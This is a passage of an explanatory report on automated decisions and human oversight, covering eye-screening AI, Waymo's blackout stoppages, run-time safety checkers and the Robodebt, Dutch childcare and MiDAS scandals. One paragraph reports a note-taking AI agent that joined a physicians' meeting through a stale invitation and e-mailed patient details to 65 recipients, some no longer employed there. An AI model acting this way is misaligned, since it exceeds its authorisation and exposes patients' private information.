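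A negative result also covers only one disease. The software flagged only five of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, which it was not designed to find. An eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cup, but a patient who hears that the eye test was fine could easily skip seeing one.

The maker accepts liability for the software's results by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This makes sense when the user, perhaps a nurse with four hours' training, cannot check the answer. In PRAIM and MASAI a radiologist still made the decision, so responsibility presumably did not shift.

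### The eye test in the field

The same system was much less useful at a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 875 inpatients there between 2020 and 2021. The staff couldn't photograph 92 of them and the software rejected the images of another 228, so only 63% got a result. Among those who did, the software's grade matched an eye doctor's examination in 54% of cases, was too severe in 41% and was too mild in 4.8%.

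Part of the difference comes from how the hospital ran the test, without drops and without allowing new photographs once the software had rejected a set. The patients also differed. They were in hospital for diabetes, were aged 8 to 92, and some had already been treated for eye disease, while the FDA authorised the system for adults of 22 or over with no previous diagnosis. The two studies therefore show more about how far the software's usefulness depends on following the original procedure than about whether the software has got better or worse.

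The software also rejected fewer images as the operator gained practice. It rejected 47% when a medical student first used the camera and none by the fourth day, but 19% after a break of more than six months. A small clinic that tests a few patients a month could stay close to the beginner's rate.

Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates a safe kind of error. Overestimates are safer than missed disease, but each one can send a patient to a specialist who may already have a long waiting list. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* describes an older comparison in which the system found 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral but flagged 332 in total, so 191 referrals were unnecessary.

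The patients without a result are a bigger worry. They were older on average than those who got one (over 60, compared with 46), and they tended to have smaller pupils and worse eyesight. Staff failed to get images from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with about 10% of all patients. Referring patients whose images are poor is therefore essential to the system's safety, because they are more likely than others to need treatment.

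A referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes an American programme in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. Of the patients screened with AI, 35% attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of the comparison group. That is a large improvement, but at that rate a clinic that detected 87% of cases would get only about 30% of its patients with the disease to a specialist in that time. Better software could raise the detection rate by at most 13 percentage points, whereas a phone call or a lift to the appointment might raise attendance by far more.

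The system's apparent accuracy also depends on the grading standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which specialists graded the images by two recognised scales. The software's sensitivity was 91% by one scale and 68% by the other.

### Normal X-rays and harmless moles

Other autonomous systems issue only reassuring results and leave anything that might be abnormal to a doctor. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. In the NHS, Skin Analytics' DERM assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions that might be cancer. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies, supported DERM's use while the NHS gathers more evidence. One reason for the interest in these systems is a shortage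 of staff. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

If a system issues only negative results on its own, its false alarms are fairly harmless because a doctor sees them anyway. But "normal" can be a much broader claim than "no diabetic retinopathy". A chest X-ray can show a tumour, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and the software has to rule out all of them. Software with high average accuracy could still perform poorly on a rare finding, just as the eye test's 87% does not apply to glaucoma. A skin-lesion system has the narrower task of assessing the mole in the photograph, but the patient or nurse has to photograph the right mole. A dermatologist who examines the patient's back may notice another one.

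### Does this evidence apply to language models?

The eye test can work without a doctor because it answers only one question, can check whether its input is good enough, and can refer patients to a specialist. A general-purpose language model that gives clinical advice does none of these things by default.

A patient can ask a chatbot about anything, so testing it takes far more work. If an operator divided clinical questions into only 100 types and wanted to show a serious-error rate below 1% for each, the 3/n rule would require 300 error-free cases of each type, or 30,000 in total. The operator would have to consider repeating the tests whenever the model changed. Abràmoff and colleagues tested one fixed version. Vara updated its software ten times during PRAIM, and the AI models three times, but radiologists were still reading every scan.

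A patient's message is also harder to check than a photograph. Software can detect blur, but a fluent message may leave out the one fact that matters. In Afrasyab's test, recent models sometimes answered such messages too definitely. A developer could require the model to ask a fixed list of questions first, as Doctronic does in Utah, but the model would then have a much narrower task than a general-purpose chatbot does.

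In most of the language-model trials described earlier, doctors used the models, and the results were mixed. Some models improved doctors' answers, but doctors did worse when a model's recommendations contained planted errors.

The strongest evidence for letting a model work alone is the trial in which GPT-4 by itself did much better on written cases than physicians who had access to it. But somebody had already examined those patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. That is much of the work in a real consultation, where the person describing the symptoms may not know which of them matter. The written cases also included none where the right response was to give no answer, as it is when the eye test rejects a photograph. So the trial supports letting a model suggest diagnoses to a doctor who has examined the patient, but it provides little evidence of how the model would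 do alone with the patient.

Hospitals are also adopting AI agents for work other than diagnosis. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people responsible for security or AI strategy in health care. It found that 28% of organisations already used agents, and 72% of industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security, so it may exaggerate the problem. But an agent can do harm without making any medical judgement. In one of Bettelheim's examples, from 2024, a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and e-mailed a summary to all 65 people on the list, some of whom no longer worked there.

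### Authorisation and monitoring in use

Besides LumineticsCore, the FDA has cleared EyeArt and AEYE-DS for diabetic eye screening, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The FDA authorises each device for a stated use, so none of them is a precedent for a system that answers medical questions in general. In both the United States and Britain, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a chatbot for general information may therefore face less scrutiny than one that sells a retinopathy test, even if patients ask the chatbot about their eyes.

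American law lets the FDA approve some future changes to a device in advance, if the maker specifies the changes and how it will test them. This suits software that improves regularly, and it partly addresses the worry about "scope creep" in Utah, because a change outside the plan may need a new review. In Great Britain, stricter rules have required makers since June 2025 to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. A missed case of retinopathy may not produce an incident report for years, so a maker could comply with such rules and still not know its device's error rate.

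Autonomy makes monitoring harder, because it removes the people who would have noticed the errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* says that removing the clinician from eye screening lets a service test more patients but ends the continual feedback on whether the results are right. In PRAIM, Vara monitored the AI's predictions live and could compare them with radiologists' decisions. The Spanish researchers say that a programme in which many examinations go without a radiologist's review would need additional quality checks, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

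A small clinic's own audit of an eye test would be too slow to detect a decline in accuracy. A clinic that tests 500 patients a year might give about 355 negative results, if its patients resembled those in the trial. Checking a tenth of these would mean about 35 reviews and one or two errors a year, too few to show a decline. The maker is better placed to run the audit. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's claim that over 1,000 clinics use the system. If each clinic sent one randomly chosen negative result a month to a specialist reading centre, the maker would have about 1,000 checked results after a month, enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% in roughly that time. The clinics would also have to send the images that the software rejected, since nearly a third of the patients with rejected images in the original trial had the disease.

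## Infrastructure: when there is little time for a human to act

If an eye test misses a patient's retinopathy, she usually has another test the next year that could catch it, but there may be only seconds to correct a mistake in running an electricity, water or traffic system. Sending doubtful cases to a person can't prevent harm that comes before the person can notice the problem, understand it and act. Safety then depends on limits and fallbacks that engineers set up beforehand.

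### How fast the process moves

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, checks whether it is too cold, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this a control loop. Power stations, water pumps and self-driving cars all depend on such loops, which run at very different speeds.

Suppose a pump is overfilling a water tank that has room for another 100 cubic metres. If the tank gains 2 cubic metres a minute, the operator has 50 minutes before the tank overflows, which may be enough to drive to the site. If it gains 50 cubic metres a minute, she has two minutes, barely enough to read the alarm and find out which tank it concerns.

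Electricity networks can allow even less time. Large generators in Europe spin in step with a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). When one power station fails, the other generators make up the missing power by giving up some of the energy of their spin, so they slow down and the frequency falls. At first it falls at a rate of

f × P ÷ (2E),

where f is the frequency, P is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. With 1 gigawatt missing and 200 gigawatt-seconds stored (both invented figures), the frequency falls by 0.125 Hz every second. Britain's network starts to cut off customers automatically at 48.8 Hz, which it would reach in just under ten seconds if nothing else responded.

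Nobody can diagnose a failed power station in ten seconds, so utilities have for decades used simple automatic controls, such as governors that let more steam into a turbine when it slows down. A shortage of time is therefore a good reason to automate, but not necessarily to use AI.

### Advice and direct control

How much time a person has also depends on what the AI system does.

| Use of AI | Example | Typical time to correct a mistake |
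|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | Warning that a generator may fail within 30 days | Days or weeks |
| Forecasting | Tomorrow's demand for electricity | Hours |
| Setting targets | Water temperature in a cooling system | Minutes |
| Direct control | Steering a car | Seconds or less |

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI with equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. Most of its examples are advisory, such as models that look for early signs of a fault or predict when a machine will need repair. Some local controllers also run small pre-trained models, for instance to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models are mostly used in the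 business offices, and the guidance says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The guidance gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The main risk it lists is replacing parts too early, which wastes money. Staff have plenty of time to compare the prediction with vibration or temperature readings. Such predictions become more dangerous if the company stops its ordinary inspections, because then nobody may notice a failure that the model misses.

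The guidance, which is voluntary, is more cautious about direct control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. This works better for slow processes than fast ones, because in a ten-second emergency a person who must approve each action is too slow to help. For the fastest control loops, the advice therefore amounts to keeping AI out, or letting it set targets that a conventional controller carries out within fixed limits.

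It is hard to say how many utilities let AI do more than advise. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, which describes a project by RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute, lists maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and operational decisions as uses of AI in sectors such as energy and water, but finds limited visibility of where and how organisations use it. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a similar problem in the United States, where the AI sector is not formally designated as critical infrastructure and so has no system for mapping its assets.

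Direct control is much easier to see on the roads. According to Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, its 3,000 driverless cars were driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

Engineers can let AI control equipment without trusting each of its decisions. In run-time assurance, a simple program checks every action the AI proposes, and a proven controller takes over if an action could be unsafe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a simpler backup based on the older 747's.

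Suppose an AI system runs the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the tank overflows above 1,000 cubic metres.

1. The AI proposes to pump in 15 cubic metres a minute for the next five minutes.
2. The checker reads the current level, which is 900 cubic metres.
3. It assumes that the town will use as little water as it ever does, 2 cubic metres a minute, so the tank could gain 13 a minute.
4. It adds the two minutes that the backup controller needs to stop the pump. After seven minutes, the tank could hold 900 + 13 × 7 = 991 cubic metres.
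5. This is below 1,000, so the checker allows the action. At a starting level of 920, the result would be 1,011, and the checker would hand the pump to the backup, a float switch that has worked for years.

In general, the checker allows an action if

x + w(T + s) ≤ M,

where x is the current level, w is the fastest possible rise, T is the time until the next check, s is the time the backup needs to stop the pump, and M is the limit. Including s is essential. A checker that looked only at the level after five minutes could allow an action that left the backup too little time to prevent an overflow.

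The formula doesn't include the AI's confidence. Even if the AI is 99.9% sure that the town is about to use a lot of water, the checker assumes that it won't. Run-time assurance can therefore stop a confident error that a referral threshold would let through. It also reduces testing, because engineers only have to prove that the checker and the backup are reliable, and these may be simple enough to analyse completely. The disadvantage is that the checker will sometimes reject a good action.

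The checker also depends on accurate measurements. If the gauge sticks at 700 cubic metres, the checker will allow the AI to flood the street. A second gauge of a different type would help. The problem is harder for a self-driving car. A checker can calculate that a car going 15 metres a second, with half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop. But it can't check that distance against a pedestrian the car's sensors have missed.

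An action can also do harm without breaking any limit the engineers set. The AI might keep the tank half-empty all week and leave the town short of water during a fire. A minimum water level would prevent that, but only if someone had thought to include one. Machines that each stay within their own limits can still do harm together. If software schedules 100,000 electric cars to start charging at the cheapest minute of the night, their combined demand may overload the local network.

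### DeepMind's data-centre cooling

DeepMind and Google combined a confidence score with fixed limits in an early system for cooling data centres. In 2016 the system only recommended actions, and operators carried them out. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly, as DeepMind described in a post called *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits. Operators could switch from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time. The energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% some months later.

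The confidence filter and the limits protect against different mistakes. If the model is confident but wrong that it can safely switch off a chiller, the filter lets the action through, but a limit on the minimum number of running chillers would stop it. If the model is unsure whether an action within the limits will save energy, only the filter can reject it. A data centre also warms up over minutes, so operators had some time to take over.

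DeepMind and Google later tried a similar approach in commercial buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues reported live experiments at two sites, run with the building-controls company Trane Technologies. The system saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. One of the main difficulties they described was keeping the system within its limits. Cooling a building is a slow, well-instrumented process, so these savings provide little evidence about systems that have to act within seconds.

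### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new.

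Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they coped well early on, but as the blackout continued into the evening, requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions, adding to traffic jams the blackout had already caused. PG&E's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic, and Waymo didn't pause its service until about 6 p.m.

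Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, meaning stops of at least two minutes from which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Waymo says just over 800 cars entered the area, so each stopped about twice on average, though some reports mistake the stoppages for 1,500 stalled cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve a car in person at least 63 times. The other 96% of stoppages seem to have ended when the car got an answer and drove on, so most of the cars were able to drive but were waiting for permission.

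SFCTA reports that at least three of the waiting cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine.

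Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since the cars referred uncertain cases to a person, as a referral system should. The company had not arranged for enough people to respond when hundreds of cars sent requests at once.

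Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to put urgent problems first. Fewer requests for remote checks will shorten the queue, but whether the change is safe depends on how often remote workers corrected the car. Dropping most checks would lose very little if they had corrected it in one request out of 10,000, but would put people at risk if they had corrected it in one out of 20.

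Critics want outside proof that the remedies work. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman says regulators should require companies to show they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. Both think companies should have to get further permits as their fleets grow.

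Waymo has been slow to release the figures that would help judge this. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January hearing at which the company gave the state regulator few details. Waymo at first claimed the number of stoppages was a trade secret. At a city hearing in March, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff.

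### How many people it takes to answer

The number of people needed to answer requests is the number of vehicles, multiplied by the requests each makes per hour and the minutes each request takes, divided by 60. If 1,000 vehicles each ask once an hour and an answer takes two minutes, the work fills

1,000 × 1 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 people.

If a blackout makes each vehicle ask ten times an hour, it fills 333 people.

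Even at quiet times, an operator needs more than 33 people, because requests come at irregular intervals. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two and a half minutes with 34 people and about three seconds with 40. A few spare people can therefore handle ordinary variation, but they do almost nothing against a tenfold surge.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. If each request took two minutes (an invented figure), they could answer 2,100 an hour, or 0.7 for each of 3,000 vehicles. If 800 cars in a blackout each asked for help after every six minutes of driving, and the assistants handled only those requests, they could answer 35 a minute. Each car would then get an answer about once every 23 minutes. In that time it would drive for six minutes, be helped for two and wait for 15, possibly in the middle of a junction.

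The staff could shorten the queue by working faster. To answer 10,000 requests an hour, 70 people would have to spend about 25 seconds on each instead of two minutes. Every car would then get an answer, but the answers would be less reliable because the staff would have less time to consider each request, just as a doctor's signature means little after a 1.2-second review.

This is a general weakness of referral by confidence. Operators usually set the threshold based on ordinary days, when doubtful cases arrive separately. A blackout, a flood or a software fault can lower every machine's confidence at once. The earlier cost rule compared the risk of an error with a fixed cost of review, but in a surge, each new request lengthens the wait for the others.

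The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests may be inadequate, which could make delays grow far beyond what a staff shortage would explain. If one car is blocking five others, none of the six can move until staff help the blocking car.

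An operator could also decide once that every car in the blacked-out district should treat dark signals as four-way stops, instead of confirming 1,000 separate crossings. Waymo's update seems to work roughly this way. Making a single decision removes the queue, but a mistake in it would affect every car in the district.

Other companies may have the same problem. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often people intervene, where those people work and how long their connection to a vehicle takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo was the only one using staff overseas, with about half of its assistants in the Philippines. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. In a surge of requests, the number of staff may matter more than their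 location, since 70 people in San Francisco would have faced the same queue.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback for a lathe or a conveyor belt, but a bad one for a pump that supplies fire hydrants or a car on a railway crossing. The right fallback can also change during an emergency. A car can reasonably wait at a junction for ten seconds, but if it waits for 20 minutes it may hold up an ambulance.

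Smith argues that the industry's standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. The standard distinguishes systems that need a person ready to take over (level 3) from those that can reach a safe state on their own (level 4). In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is closer to level 3, even if nobody is in the driver's seat.

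Remote staff can do little to move such a car. Waymo's assistants give advice but don't drive. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a lane at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training. If the car still won't move, someone has to travel to it, perhaps through traffic it is helping to block.

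Cars have since stopped in the wrong place for other reasons, so an update about power cuts evidently doesn't prepare them for everything that might stop them. On 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo vehicles after San Francisco's fireworks. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some stood so long that their batteries ran out. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. Waymo had already recalled its software earlier that year because a car encountered a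 flooded road in San Antonio.

Waymo's cars may still be safer overall than human drivers. The company told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. This is Waymo's own comparison, but if it is even roughly right, banning the cars to avoid traffic jams could do the city more harm than good. Caution at junctions may also partly explain the good record, so cars that cross more decisively could block fewer streets but cause more crashes.

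A better fallback would start earlier. A company could stop sending cars into a blacked-out area as soon as the queue for help passed a set length, and have the cars already there park at the kerb while traffic was still moving. Waymo eventually did both. It says it let passengers finish their trips first, which is reasonable for each passenger but left more cars on the road as the queue grew.

The CISA guidance applies the same idea to industrial plants. It tells operators to decide in advance when equipment should go back to a non-AI system, and to make sure their emergency plans cover AI failures and ways to bypass the AI. This works only if the backup doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Smith points out that the cars could not have received any remote help if the blackout had also knocked out the mobile networks, which an earthquake could easily do.

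### Shared suppliers

A backup is harder to arrange when many organisations depend on the same AI company or data centre. Suppose ten water utilities use AI services that each fail 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If each has a separate supplier and the failures are independent, two or more utilities will be without AI at the same time for about 24 minutes a year. If all ten share one supplier, they will all lose AI at the same time for about nine hours a year. Each utility's average downtime is the same in both cases, but with a shared supplier, none of them can lend staff to a neighbour during an outage. A large supplier may fail less often than small ones, which could make sharing the better choice for a utility that can run safely by hand.

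*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, adds that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to manage the power grid, but it also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a blackout could disable the AI tools that a utility needs to restore power. The paper also warns that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have.

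Its example of an AI failure that cuts off power and leaves pipes dry is a warning about what might happen. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) likewise warns that an interruption at a data centre could set off failures in other critical systems. The San Francisco cases are documented, but they involve only one company's cars, and a fire, not AI, started the blackout. They are good evidence that a surge can overwhelm remote staff, but much weaker evidence about what AI would do to a power grid.

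RAND's project is developing indicators to replace some of this guesswork. They cover how much a sector uses AI, what makes that use fragile, and how well prepared organisations are to recover. The project lists possible weaknesses, including reliance on a few vendors, failures that spread between systems, and staff losing the skill to work without AI. Whether staff lose this skill remains uncertain, even among the colonoscopists researchers have tested.

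Operators can reduce their dependence through contracts. CISA advises them to ask vendors which products contain AI, where the models run, and whether the equipment works without a constant internet connection. They should also keep the ability to switch AI features off. This is of little use if nobody remembers how to run the plant without AI, so a utility could switch the AI off for a planned day every few months and record how long its staff take to regain control. If they need 40 minutes and a tank can overflow in 20, the utility needs a faster automatic backup or a bigger tank.

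## Public administration: wrong rules, mass decisions and the right to a human

A benefits office usually has weeks to correct a mistake, while a grid operator may have seconds, but the extra time helps only if someone in the office notices the mistake. Some of the worst failures in public administration came from computers that correctly applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Robodebt

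Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to identify supposed welfare overpayments and demand the money back. By law, the payment for each fortnight depended on what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The system divided that amount evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

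Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year. In the second half she earns nothing, claims unemployment benefit and truthfully declares no income. Averaging over 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$500 in each one, including the 13 in which she had no work. Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, sets out the rules for the earliest years Robodebt covered. Recipients could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing benefit. They then lost 50 cents of each dollar up to A$250 and 60 cents of each dollar above that. An income of A$500 would therefore have reduced her payment by

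0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (500 − 250) = A$244.

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$3,172, or nearly A$3,500 with the 10% penalty the system could add. She owes nothing.

This was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. A confidence score for the calculation would have shown no uncertainty, because 13,000 divided by 26 is always 500. A statistician could have estimated how likely each person's pay was to be steady, but only someone who already doubted the rule would have thought to ask for that estimate.

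The department had compared the same records for years, but only to choose cases for staff to investigate. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. Staff could require employers to say exactly what they had paid and when. For 2016–17, the department planned 783,000 automated reviews, which treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt and left recipients to find the employers' evidence themselves.

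Failing to respond also counted against people. According to the extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off them. Some people logged on and confirmed their yearly income without knowing the system would average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

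Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. He had checked the software against the department's own rules, and it followed them. Of the people who made contact, 20% turned out to owe nothing, but Glenn rejected calling this an "error rate" because the manual process had produced a similar figure. The 20% left out everyone who hadn't replied, and under the old process staff would have looked for evidence before charging those people. Government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014 about whether averaging was lawful. Glenn's report didn't examine that question, but ministers then cited it as proof that averaging was lawful.

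There were many other warnings. From December 2016, newspapers reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. ANU Reporter quotes the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking that "they can't possibly have done that". A tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone did not prove that the money was owed. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped the practice in November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court.

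By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to refund the money and cancel the debts, and paid another A$112 million in a settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement with up to A$475 million in compensation, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew. People who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments should arrive by July 2028. The settlement also covers some bereaved relatives, because many documented deaths are connected with the debts.

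The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. Until 2019, officials and the highest administrative court read the law as meaning that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the fees could lose the whole benefit. This rule came from their interpretation of the law, not from an algorithm. Under it, a mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 might have to repay the full €10,000.

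From 2013, the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, who couldn't see why they had scored so high. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In other cases, human investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to all the families who used it.

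A model selected people for checks, but officials decided that those people had to repay money, and judges upheld the decisions. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, give the software too large a role when they write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud. They also write that the state took more than 2,000 children into care, but that number includes children from affected families who went into care for other reasons.

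The families' lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, but assessing their further losses has taken years. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents officials checked, but those parents would still have faced ruinous debts for small lapses. A milder law would have prevented most of those debts even with a biased model, though foreign parents would still have been checked more often.

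### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they hadn't worked. If it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could automatically determine that they had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much owed $5,000 before interest.

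Claimants' lawyers sued in 2015, and the state stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone. It later reviewed its findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, or about 44,000 in total. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still far too high. Fraud requires intent, and an official who sees only a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire has no evidence of it. The state refunded about $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

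| | Fault in law or policy | Fault in the software | If only the software had been fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging had no legal basis, and recipients had to disprove the debt | It sometimes deleted declared income or counted earnings twice | Averaging would still have created false debts |
| Dutch benefits | A small lapse could cost the whole benefit | Foreign nationality raised the risk score | Other parents would have faced the same debts |
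| MiDAS | Silence could count as fraud, with a fourfold penalty | It misread or mismatched records | People who missed the questionnaire would still have been at risk |

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it an "oversight fallacy" to rely on a person to review outputs after designers and politicians have made the important choices. He recommends setting limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone. Such limits would help with faults like the nationality factor, but they would have done less about Robodebt, because ministers wanted the scheme and the people setting the limits would have worked for them. Someone independent has to be able to stop such a scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the Commissioner's finding that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies had failed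 to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

### WISeR: treatment requests in six American states

Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, has traditionally required doctors to get approval before treatment only in limited circumstances. In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must request approval for certain treatments that CMS considers overused or prone to fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. A technology company in each state uses AI to assess the requests. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that the government justifies the trial mainly by citing an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of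 minimal benefit.

CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*. Knowles adds that these clinicians work for the technology companies. He describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who is in pain whenever he is on his feet. The programme refused him a steroid injection three times, although his doctors sent more documents, and after the third refusal he learned that AI had made the decision. If the company followed the rules, a clinician had confirmed each refusal, but Magnuson could not know whether that person had read his file or just approved the AI's answer. CMS could settle this by publishing how long clinicians spend on each refusal and how often they overrule the software.

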